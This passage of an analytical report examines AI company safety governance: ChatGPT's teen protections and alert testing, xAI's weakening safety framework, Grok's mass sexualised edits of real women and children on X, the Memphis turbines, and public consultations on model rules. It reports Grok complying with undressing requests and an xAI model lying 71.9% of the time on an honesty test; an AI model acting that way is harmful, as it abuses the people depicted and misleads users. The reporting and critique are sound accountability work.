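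OpenAI's own guides also determine which answers count as "faulty". The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had decided by tossing coins. All of these figures describe ChatGPT's answers and don't measure whether users were safer afterwards, which would require following people over time.

### Independent tests

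A few weeks after OpenAI introduced parental controls, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers but acknowledged that its safeguards had improved. In a second assessment that November, conducted with psychiatrists from Stanford, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all got better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still failed to recognise other conditions common among young people.

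The most thorough test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, from October 2026. Testers sent ChatGPT about 2,000 messages from teenage accounts before the August launch and the same kinds of messages afterwards. The set included 390 different messages about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor.

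ChatGPT did somewhat worse after the launch. According to Raj, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the share of answers to those messages that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that referred the user to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. The share offering any medical resource or hotline fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay.

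The testers also tried to find out when OpenAI alerts a parent. They linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and held conversations lasting from five minutes to an hour, each of which explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. In the wider testing, which ran for weeks, parent accounts received four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure. Common Sense concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, a parent might not be alerted when a teenager mentions suicide once after months of homework questions.

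OpenAI disputes this. It told Common Sense that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that much of the testing may have finished too early. Common Sense replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no timely alert, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after seeing the draft findings, so until then a parent who linked an account on the evening of a crisis would have had no reason to expect it. OpenAI also says its own data show that ChatGPT displayed hotlines to minors more often over the period. Both organizations could be right, for instance if more teenagers were raising these subjects.

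The test has other weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the decline can't be attributed to the teen settings. Adults played the teenagers, all from the San Francisco Bay Area, and Common Sense didn't measure how often its raters agreed. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the test, gets part of its funding from industry. Still, Common Sense gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "Unacceptable", nine months after the joint ballot proposal, so the alliance doesn't seem to have made it more lenient.

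OpenAI released its first figures on teenage use the same day. Teenagers spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% talked to it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. Many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway, so OpenAI would need a comparison group without reminders to show that the reminders work.

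Even perfect alerts would reach only families who set them up. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says that most families got little benefit from parental controls on social media because parents often found them confusing or never turned them on.

### Clinicians or families

OpenAI could argue that it consulted the right people. A bereaved parent knows one terrible case in detail, while a psychiatrist may have treated hundreds of suicidal patients, including the ones who recovered. Some intuitive rules are also dangerous. A parent might reasonably want an alert at the first mention of self-harm, but one of the fictional teenagers in Common Sense's test lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have made things much worse. Asking grieving people to review transcripts could also hurt them.

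This is a strong argument for letting clinicians decide how ChatGPT should reply to someone in danger. It is weaker for alerts, where much of the decision is how many false alarms to accept for each real warning. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's 0.15%. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people at risk and almost 10,000 who aren't. These error rates are invented, but any detector for something this rare has the same problem. Clinicians can explain what a false alarm does to a family, but the parents and teenagers who would live with the result have a special authority, which clinicians lack, to judge whether about seven false alarms for each real warning is acceptable.

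OpenAI could leave the wording of replies to clinicians and give parents and teenagers seats on a panel that sets the threshold for alerts, with the same clinicians advising the panel. Bereaved families who wanted to take part might be especially good at noticing failures that a test set leaves out, such as a chatbot that answers each message acceptably while a teenager withdraws from everyone else over three months.

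### The later lawsuits

Many more families have sued since the Raines did. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a California court had coordinated some of the cases into one proceeding. The company promised to handle them with care and asked people to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out much of what happened. That request is fair, since most of what is publicly known about individual deaths comes from one side.

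Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. In August, Meta agreed to settle similar claims by paying up to $18 billion and limiting teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. A court or a settlement could therefore force OpenAI to make changes that its advisers can't require.

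Private plaintiffs filed four suits on the same day as the eight states. One came from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. They say that he raised suicide with ChatGPT 23 days before his death and that nobody warned them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in December it was still unclear whether the law can hold the company responsible. Besides damages, the Habibs want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until its safety is independently verified, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). That would let someone outside OpenAI keep the product from children, a power the company hasn't offered to any of the groups it consults.

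## xAI's framework, sexualised images and the Memphis data centre

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok and has owned the social network X since March 2025. Its safety framework deals mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The people who have complained most about the company had other problems. Some found sexualised pictures of themselves on X, and others lived near the gas turbines that powered its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

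AgentWiki's *xAI and Grok* says xAI merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket business, in February 2026. The combined company listed its shares in June and renamed its AI business SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

### Four versions of the framework

| Version | Harm in focus | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
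| February 2025 (draft) | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Provisional limits on six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and on lying and power-seeking |
| 20 August 2025 | The same | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry; lies less than half the time on an honesty test |
| 30 December 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same two |
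| 30 June 2026 | No figure | None |

xAI's draft framework (2025) gave each limit as "X%" with an example beside it. The example for a test of practical virology was 15%. At the time, expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and the best AI models scored 35.4%. xAI would consider its safeguards adequate only if Grok stayed within such limits, so Grok would have had to score well below the best existing models, presumably by refusing many questions. This would have been demanding, but the draft applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop.

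xAI promised an update within three months and took six. In the August version, xAI (2025) kept the virology test but set no limit for it. The one remaining limit on misuse was new, and used a set of questions that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It measures how often Grok answers, not how much it knows, so it gives little idea of the danger if someone gets round the refusals.

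The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that xAI did not tie either of the August limits to a particular threat or safeguard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counts xAI among nine companies with capability thresholds, so whether xAI dropped its thresholds depends partly on how strictly the term is defined.

The honesty limit was lenient, but xAI still exceeded it. A week after the August version came out, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that this didn't matter much because few people would use the model as a general assistant. That may be true, but the framework contained no exception for coding models.

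Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had also weakened its commitments to involve outside parties. In the draft, xAI committed to having external teams attack Grok's safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat. In the August version, it no longer commits to external testing of safeguards and says only that it "may" notify the authorities.

SecureBio, the US standards agency NIST, the think tank RAND and the engineering biology consortium EBRC helped xAI identify the steps in developing biological and chemical weapons at which Grok should refuse to help. Stelling and colleagues consider the resulting threat model the best published in any framework. As at the other companies, there is no sign that the public had a say in how much risk was acceptable.

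The June 2026 version of xAI's framework, which appears to be the current one, follows the European Union's code of practice and adds harmful manipulation to its list of risks (xAI, 2026). The company promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but gives no death toll, sum of money or test score for deciding this. It lists "community consultations" and research on effects on "vulnerable groups" among the ways it might gather information about a risk, but the list also includes web searches, so xAI could comply without consulting anybody.

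### The images on X

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed, in bikinis or in sexual positions. Grok posted the results publicly. At the peak in early January, Grok was undressing people thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

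The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, studied images that Grok made in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, including images of men and children. It used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 and scaled up the results to the full set of roughly 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample were sexualised, which implies about three million in total, and that 101 of those probably showed children, which implies about 23,000. If the sample was random, sampling error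 alone could put the true number of sexualised images of children anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age could move it further.

The centre's total of three million is a count of images rather than victims, since one person could appear in many images. It includes any image that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or with bodily fluids, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. The pictures Musk reposted of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis would presumably count. The centre did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or try to establish consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. These problems make the total for adults hard to interpret, but they matter much less for children, who cannot consent to sexualised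 images.

The targets included many famous women, among them Taylor Swift and Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. But in an early analysis of data up to 2 January, AI Forensics (2026) found that only 6% of images showed public figures. Many of the others presumably showed private individuals, who would find it much harder to get the company's attention.

X restricted the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January. By the middle of the month it had also blocked users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Futurism reports that X and xAI said they would stop users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. Elsewhere, users could apparently still generate these images without the consent of the person shown.

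X was slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still accessible on the platform, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X took down a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open the image.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January. The timing suggests this pressure influenced the mid-January restrictions, though victims and journalists had already been complaining for two weeks.

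Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January. She alleged that Grok had continued to produce sexualised images of her after she asked it to stop. xAI sued her in return, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas.

### Which rules covered the images

None of the four versions of the framework mentions sexualised images. xAI adopted the third on 30 December, when users were already sending Grok large numbers of requests for such images. In that version, xAI (2025) took its definition of catastrophe from California law, which counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a few causes, such as weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that escape control. Sexualised images clearly fall outside this definition, regardless of how many are produced.

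xAI's "basic refusal policy", which is part of the framework, could arguably have applied to some of them. Under this policy, the company trains Grok to decline requests that show clear intent to commit a crime that could severely harm others. Sexual images of children would seem to qualify, but xAI set no test or limit for them as it had for biology. It could have done so, since Cohere's framework names child sexual exploitation as a risk, as METR notes.

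The company also described Grok's presence on X as a safeguard, saying staff could watch its public conversations and respond rapidly to the kinds of risk the framework covers. The images appeared in those conversations, and xAI took about ten days to introduce its first major restriction.

Still, a framework for catastrophes isn't meant to cover every harm, and the omission would matter little if another rule had prevented the harm. xAI's self-written acceptable use policy already prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. The policy clearly covered sexualised images of children, but it may not have covered many of the images of adults, because it is debatable whether a picture of a woman in a bikini is pornographic.

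An acceptable use policy mainly binds customers, whereas a safety framework binds the developer. xAI had made no comparable public commitment about undressing people, although it had plenty of warning. In May 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) cited a report that Grok would undress women in photos on request. xAI could have tested for this cheaply, using photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, before giving millions of people an image editor.

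It would have needed a much stricter limit than the one for biology, because when abuse is this easy and popular, even a low failure rate in testing can mean a great many victims. If users made three million such requests and Grok complied with one in twenty, it would produce 150,000 images.

Victim support organisations could have helped xAI decide whether a bikini picture made without consent is abuse and how quickly X should remove it, as SecureBio helped with biology. xAI doesn't appear to have given them any role. A woman who found a digitally undressed image of herself on X could report the post, go to the press, complain to a regulator or sue. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. This is an improvement, but it only helps once the image is public.

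### The turbines in Memphis

xAI opened its Colossus data centre in south-west Memphis in 2024. It is a few miles from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood in an area that already had an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas power station. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. These emit formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, and nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog and can make asthma worse.

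xAI ran turbines for about a year without an air permit. The company and the county health department said that temporary turbines didn't need one if they stayed in place for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group representing the civil rights group NAACP, argued that the federal Clean Air Act contained no such exemption. In spring 2025 the law centre photographed 35 turbines from the air. The mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 were running, but thermal images taken for the law centre appeared to show heat coming from 33.

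On 2 July 2025 the health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, valid until January 2027. It required pollution controls and limited nitrogen oxides to 87 tons a year. The law centre had estimated that all 35 turbines could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the law centre's estimate assumes more turbines, running at high output without the same controls. But they suggest that the permit could greatly reduce the pollution local people breathe, and that the year without one exposed them to more of it.

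It is less clear how much pollution reached residents. The city commissioned air samples at three sites on two days in June 2025 and announced that none of the ten pollutants tested had reached a dangerous level. The law centre objected that the city had not measured ozone, the main component of smog, and that two days of sampling was weak evidence of exposure over a year. Researchers at the University of Tennessee later found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79% since xAI arrived.

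Both findings can be true. Peaks can rise sharply while the air on two particular days stays within safe limits, and a satellite can't easily separate xAI's exhaust from that of nearby industry. Neither finding shows whether the turbines made anyone ill. Continuous monitoring in the neighbourhoods, starting before the turbines arrived, would have been much more informative.

The NAACP notified xAI in June 2025 that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act. Local groups appealed against the permit after the county issued it. xAI replied that its turbines complied with the law and that its new pollution controls would make the site one of the cleanest of its kind. The company later installed more turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for a second data centre, and the NAACP threatened to sue over those in February 2026.

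xAI's framework doesn't cover air pollution, and there is little reason why it should, since a turbine is equally dirty whatever the computers beside it are doing. The relevant rules were in the Clean Air Act, which Congress wrote and local officials applied. Unlike anything xAI had written, the permit process gave residents a public hearing, in April 2025, and a right of appeal. On the five-step scale, the hearing was only consultation, while the right to go to court gave residents a chance of enforcing the rules.

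By the time of the hearing, the turbines residents were commenting on had already been running for months. xAI could have prevented this with a simple rule of its own, such as not starting a turbine before it had a permit. Residents' groups could have chosen where to put the air monitors, because they know where their children play and the choice requires no knowledge of AI.

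## Public consultations on how models should behave

Memphis residents got a hearing because the air pollution permit process included one. No law requires AI companies to ask the public how their chatbots should behave, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all done so, usually by recruiting about a thousand people online. Judging capability thresholds takes technical knowledge, but anyone can have a view on whether a chatbot should take sides in an argument about immigration.

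Anthropic sets out the behaviour it wants from its models in Claude's constitution, and OpenAI does the same in the Model Spec. Both companies use these texts in training, so a single sentence suggested by the public could affect millions of conversations. Very few sentences in the two documents can be traced to public input.

### From votes to a trained model

The best-documented exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. Anthropic already used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges possible answers against written principles and learns from those judgements. Anthropic had chosen the principles itself, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. CIP saw this as a chance for public input, because people can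 read and write principles without knowing anything about training algorithms.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the team got from a survey to a model.

1. Recruitment. The team recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region. It couldn't match them on race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. It also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends.
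2. Voting. The invitation, reproduced in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), was to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" On a platform called Polis, participants marked statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
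3. Moderation. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
4. Selection. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The team then scored each statement by how well it did in both groups.
5. Drafting. The team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
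6. Training. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same.

The selection score, called group-aware consensus, is the share of one group that agrees with a statement multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own text. This put the cut-off at about 0.72. With groups of 708 and 386 people, the sizes in the published chart, a statement that everyone in the larger group but only 60% of the smaller group agreed with would have about 86% support overall, but it would fail because its score would be 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

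Huang and colleagues openly acknowledge that they had to use their own judgement at nearly every stage. The moderation rules probably mattered most. The team removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything. The exercise produced only text for training, so it couldn't address whether a chatbot should ever alert the police or a parent, which is one of the most contested questions about these products.

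### What the public's constitution changed

About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality, answers that are easy to understand, and adapting to people with disabilities. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

The model that Anthropic trained on the public's text showed less social bias than the comparison model. Huang and colleagues tested both with BBQ, a set of questions that don't contain enough information to answer, to see whether the models would rely on stereotypes. The public's model did better on all nine kinds of bias, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It was about as good at mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%) and language understanding (72.3% against 72.4%), and people who chatted with both models found little difference in how helpful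 or harmless they were.

The two models sometimes behaved differently in conversation. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined to give an opinion on political questions more often than the other model did.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules without making a model less capable, but weaker evidence that their principles reduced bias. Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution, so chance could explain part of the difference in bias, and the team had no direct way to measure whether a model followed its constitution. Anthropic also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is often the hardest part of writing rules.

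### Ten people in a thousand

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. This is a little unfair, because the selection score required support from both groups. But the software formed those groups from voting patterns, and a small community's views can be lost in either group's totals.

Suppose 1% of the population is blind and uses screen readers, software that reads text aloud. A representative sample of 1,000 people would include about ten of them. The participants vote on the principle "The AI should answer with pictures and charts wherever it can". All ten blind participants reject it because their software can't read the pictures, while 90% of the other 990 support it. Total support is 891 out of 1,000, and it would have been 901 if all ten had agreed, so their votes change the result by one percentage point.

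Anthropic's score wouldn't protect these ten people. If the software put all ten in the smaller of two groups, with 400 members, and support was 88% in that group and 90% in the other, the score would be about 0.79, well above the cut-off.

| Method | Blind participants | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 10 | 89% agree | Adopted |
| Two groups based on voting patterns | 10 | Score of 0.79 | Adopted |
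| Oversampling, then weighting | 200 | 89% agree overall, and no blind participant does | Adopted |
| Separate vote for blind people | 200 | 89% agree overall, and no blind participant does | Rejected |

Oversampling means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population. It helps because ten people are too few to show reliably what their group thinks. If blind people were evenly split on a principle, about a third of samples of ten would still show a majority of at least seven to three. With 200 people, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. But researchers would normally count each of those 200 votes as one twentieth of a vote to keep the overall result representative. The company could therefore have good evidence that blind people object to a principle and still adopt it.

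A separate vote gives blind participants power, because the principle then also needs a majority among them. But someone has to decide which groups get a separate vote. If fifty groups could each veto any principle, few would pass. A sensible compromise would be to hold a separate vote only where a principle affects a group differently from everyone else, and to redraft the principle if that group rejects it. In this case the redraft is easy, since it could call for pictures with a description of each one in words.

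Majorities can also support the interests of small groups. The real exercise produced a principle about people with disabilities without giving them a separate vote. Simple voting works reasonably well for a small group that other people sympathise with, but much less well for one whose interests conflict with the majority's.

Anthropic has also suggested using the method to tailor models to particular communities. This could give blind users a model that suits them. It wouldn't help a woman when someone else tries to use a model to undress her in a photograph, because she is affected by how the model responds to that person. The 2023 sample also left out everyone under 18.

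### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI began in 2023 with a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to decide how AI should behave. OpenAI said the results would not bind the company. Its *Collective Alignment* lists problems the teams met, such as reaching people with poor internet access and combining diverse views into a coherent text.

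OpenAI took part in a separate CIP exercise in June 2023, in which 1,000 Americans ranked and proposed priorities for making AI safe. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, the company agreed to consider the results and respond to them. This is a modest promise, but it does commit OpenAI to responding even to results it finds awkward.

After the grants, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to gather public feedback and build it into its systems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic* reported. The team's main study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, which probably favoured people with more education in several of these countries.

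Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between five and twenty invented requests on sensitive subjects, and explained the rankings. Participants never read the Model Spec, but OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking read it and rank the same answers. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

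The 80% figure is only a loose measure of public approval of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had earlier trained GPT-5 Thinking on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model read the Spec. The model may therefore have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like. OpenAI also chose the requests, and a different set could have produced a different figure.

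To turn the disagreements into proposals, OpenAI tried both an automated system and a researcher who read the responses. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated system missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both describe these three decisions:

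| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that persuasive political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted | Clarifies the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and product work |

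OpenAI wants long-term research on how erotic chats affect users and their emotional attachments before it revives its shelved adult mode, according to Blaze Media's *Sexting with chatbots is too far, OpenAI decides* (2026).

In these three cases, OpenAI clarified an existing rule as the public wanted but did not make either of the changes that would have loosened one. It may well have been right both times. OpenAI admits that the survey asked people to judge erotic answers without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. That is a good reason not to let a quick survey decide, but it is also a reason to run a better one, since people can weigh children's safety if asked.

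Two other features of the study limited participants' influence. OpenAI didn't show them the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec. The public therefore has the least influence over the highest-ranking rules, which users can't override. Users who dislike a default can often tell the chatbot to behave differently.

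### How views get lost in a summary

In January 2026 OpenAI published more of what the participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 requests, along with a shorter version that keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant perspectives.

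One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. The full list includes separate suggestions that the chatbot explain the relevant Islamic context and that it avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked. The short list omits both. Its suggestions are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Most of this advice is sensible, but Senegal is mostly Muslim, and the point about Islam may well have mattered to people there. Participants didn't see each other's written suggestions, so they couldn't support them.

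Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore predict people's preferences to some extent, but not well enough to replace asking them.

### Meta's forums and the large survey of 2026

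Meta has tried deliberation, in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before they answer questions about it. In October 2023, it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a Community Forum on generative AI, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Most accepted chatbots that seem human or remember earlier conversations, if users know about it. Meta held another forum in five other countries the following year.

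Deliberation fixes some of the problems with OpenAI's survey, because participants have time to hear about the trade-offs. But Meta chose the subject and kept the decision, and it could satisfy the main condition with a short notice on the screen. The rules that most needed outside scrutiny were not public. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. A forum of parents would probably have objected at once if Meta had shown them the passage.

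Anthropic has since run a much larger survey, of nearly 52,000 Americans, in November and December 2025, and published the first results in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% feared that AI would cause job losses and 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on it, while 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. A representative sample of this size would include about 520 people from a group that makes up 1% of the population, enough to report their views separately. But these results cover people's hopes and fears about AI in general, which a company can't use to train a model in the way that it can use principles.

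### The documents now in force

One of the many principles that the public wrote in the 2023 exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, reached a commercial product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights. This is probably the clearest case of a public consultation changing a frontier developer's rules.

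In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a much longer text about Claude's character and values. In this new constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to treat people of all political views fairly and to consider the protection of vulnerable groups. Both resemble what the public wanted in 2023, but about half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's own text, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the public influenced the new one. Anthropic said it had sought comments on the new text from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it doesn't appear to have held another public vote.

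The new format would make such a vote harder because it is a long essay whose parts are meant to fit together. People can easily approve or reject a single principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and a company can add it to a list or leave it out. How to insert a popular sentence into an essay is much less obvious. Anthropic could still ask people to choose between two versions of a passage, or to judge how Claude handles particular cases.

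OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares the move to Anthropic's use of a written constitution. But thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* finds that the Spec still consists of rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character. A rule-based document should be easier for the public to amend one rule at a time.

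There is little sign that the public helped change this version. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes additions on privacy and memory, human oversight and the side effects of a model's actions, but doesn't connect any of them with a consultation. OpenAI invited comments on the values and the trade-offs between them when it released the finished text. The people most likely to respond are those like thezvi, who goes through each new version line by line. A teenager or a data worker is unlikely to do that unless somebody asks them and pays for their time.

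OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that many changes to the Spec since its first version came from public feedback. It counts feedback forms, published criticism and organised consultations together, so readers cannot tell how much the consultations contributed. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

### Why companies seldom consult the public

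The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that takes no money from technology companies, asked people in the industry about this just before these exercises began. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. The practitioners generally thought that public participation could make AI better for society, but they described several obstacles:

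- It takes a lot of money and staff time.
- Scattered individuals and teams do it, with little coordination across the company.
- Some worry about exploiting participants, who give their time and experience to a profitable company.
- Companies have no incentive to disclose what they have done.
- It is often unclear where and how people will use the system.

Groves and colleagues conclude that the result is piecemeal, gives participants no power over decisions and has little lasting effect on the labs. Their twelve interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. They also looked for people interested in participatory or responsible AI, so the typical manager is probably less enthusiastic than those they interviewed.

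The first obstacle has become less convincing, since a company that can survey 52,000 people can afford to recruit 200 blind people. The last obstacle is more serious for frontier developers because a general-purpose model could affect almost anyone, whereas a hospital that buys a scheduling system knows which patients and nurses it will affect. Still, uncertainty about future uses does not justify leaving out the groups that AI systems have already harmed.

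*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a newer paper, found that a model's answers to the same question tend to be so alike that people can't express their real disagreements by ranking them. A company relying on such rankings could easily mistake a narrow choice of answers for a public consensus. To avoid this, the paper prompted the model for deliberately different answers, and used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. OpenAI had taken a similar precaution in its 2025 study by generating answers that reflected different opinions.

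### Legitimacy without power

The main criticism of all these exercises is that a company gains public legitimacy from them without giving up any control. On the five-step scale they are consultations, which Arnstein classed as tokenism. Groves and colleagues cite research on "participation washing", in which organisations take people's time and ideas and give them little in return. The same worry applied to the non-binding advice of OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission. OpenAI describes greater legitimacy as a key goal of its surveys. It also recognises that people may not accept a heavily automated process as legitimate, but a human process that leaves every decision with the company has much the same problem.

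OpenAI replies that it has to consider dangers that participants can't see in a single conversation. For example, someone may reasonably want a political message tailored to their neighbour, but the company has to consider a campaign that sends ten million such messages. OpenAI also argues that publishing the Model Spec lets anyone check whether a behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and object to it. It describes the 2025 study as an early experiment, which is fair given that it surveyed 1,000 people.

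This reply is a persuasive argument against adopting whatever a survey recommends. A thousand people recruited by a company have no democratic mandate either, and their majority could be wrong or unkind to a minority. OpenAI also did more than most companies by publishing its data and some of the recommendations it rejected, which lets outsiders criticise its decisions.

A company could still give the public a binding say on some rules while taking almost no risk. It could write two versions of a rule that it considers equally safe, such as one on how readily a chatbot should volunteer an opinion, and commit in advance to adopting whichever version a public panel prefers. None of the consultations by Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta appears to have included such a commitment.

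## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

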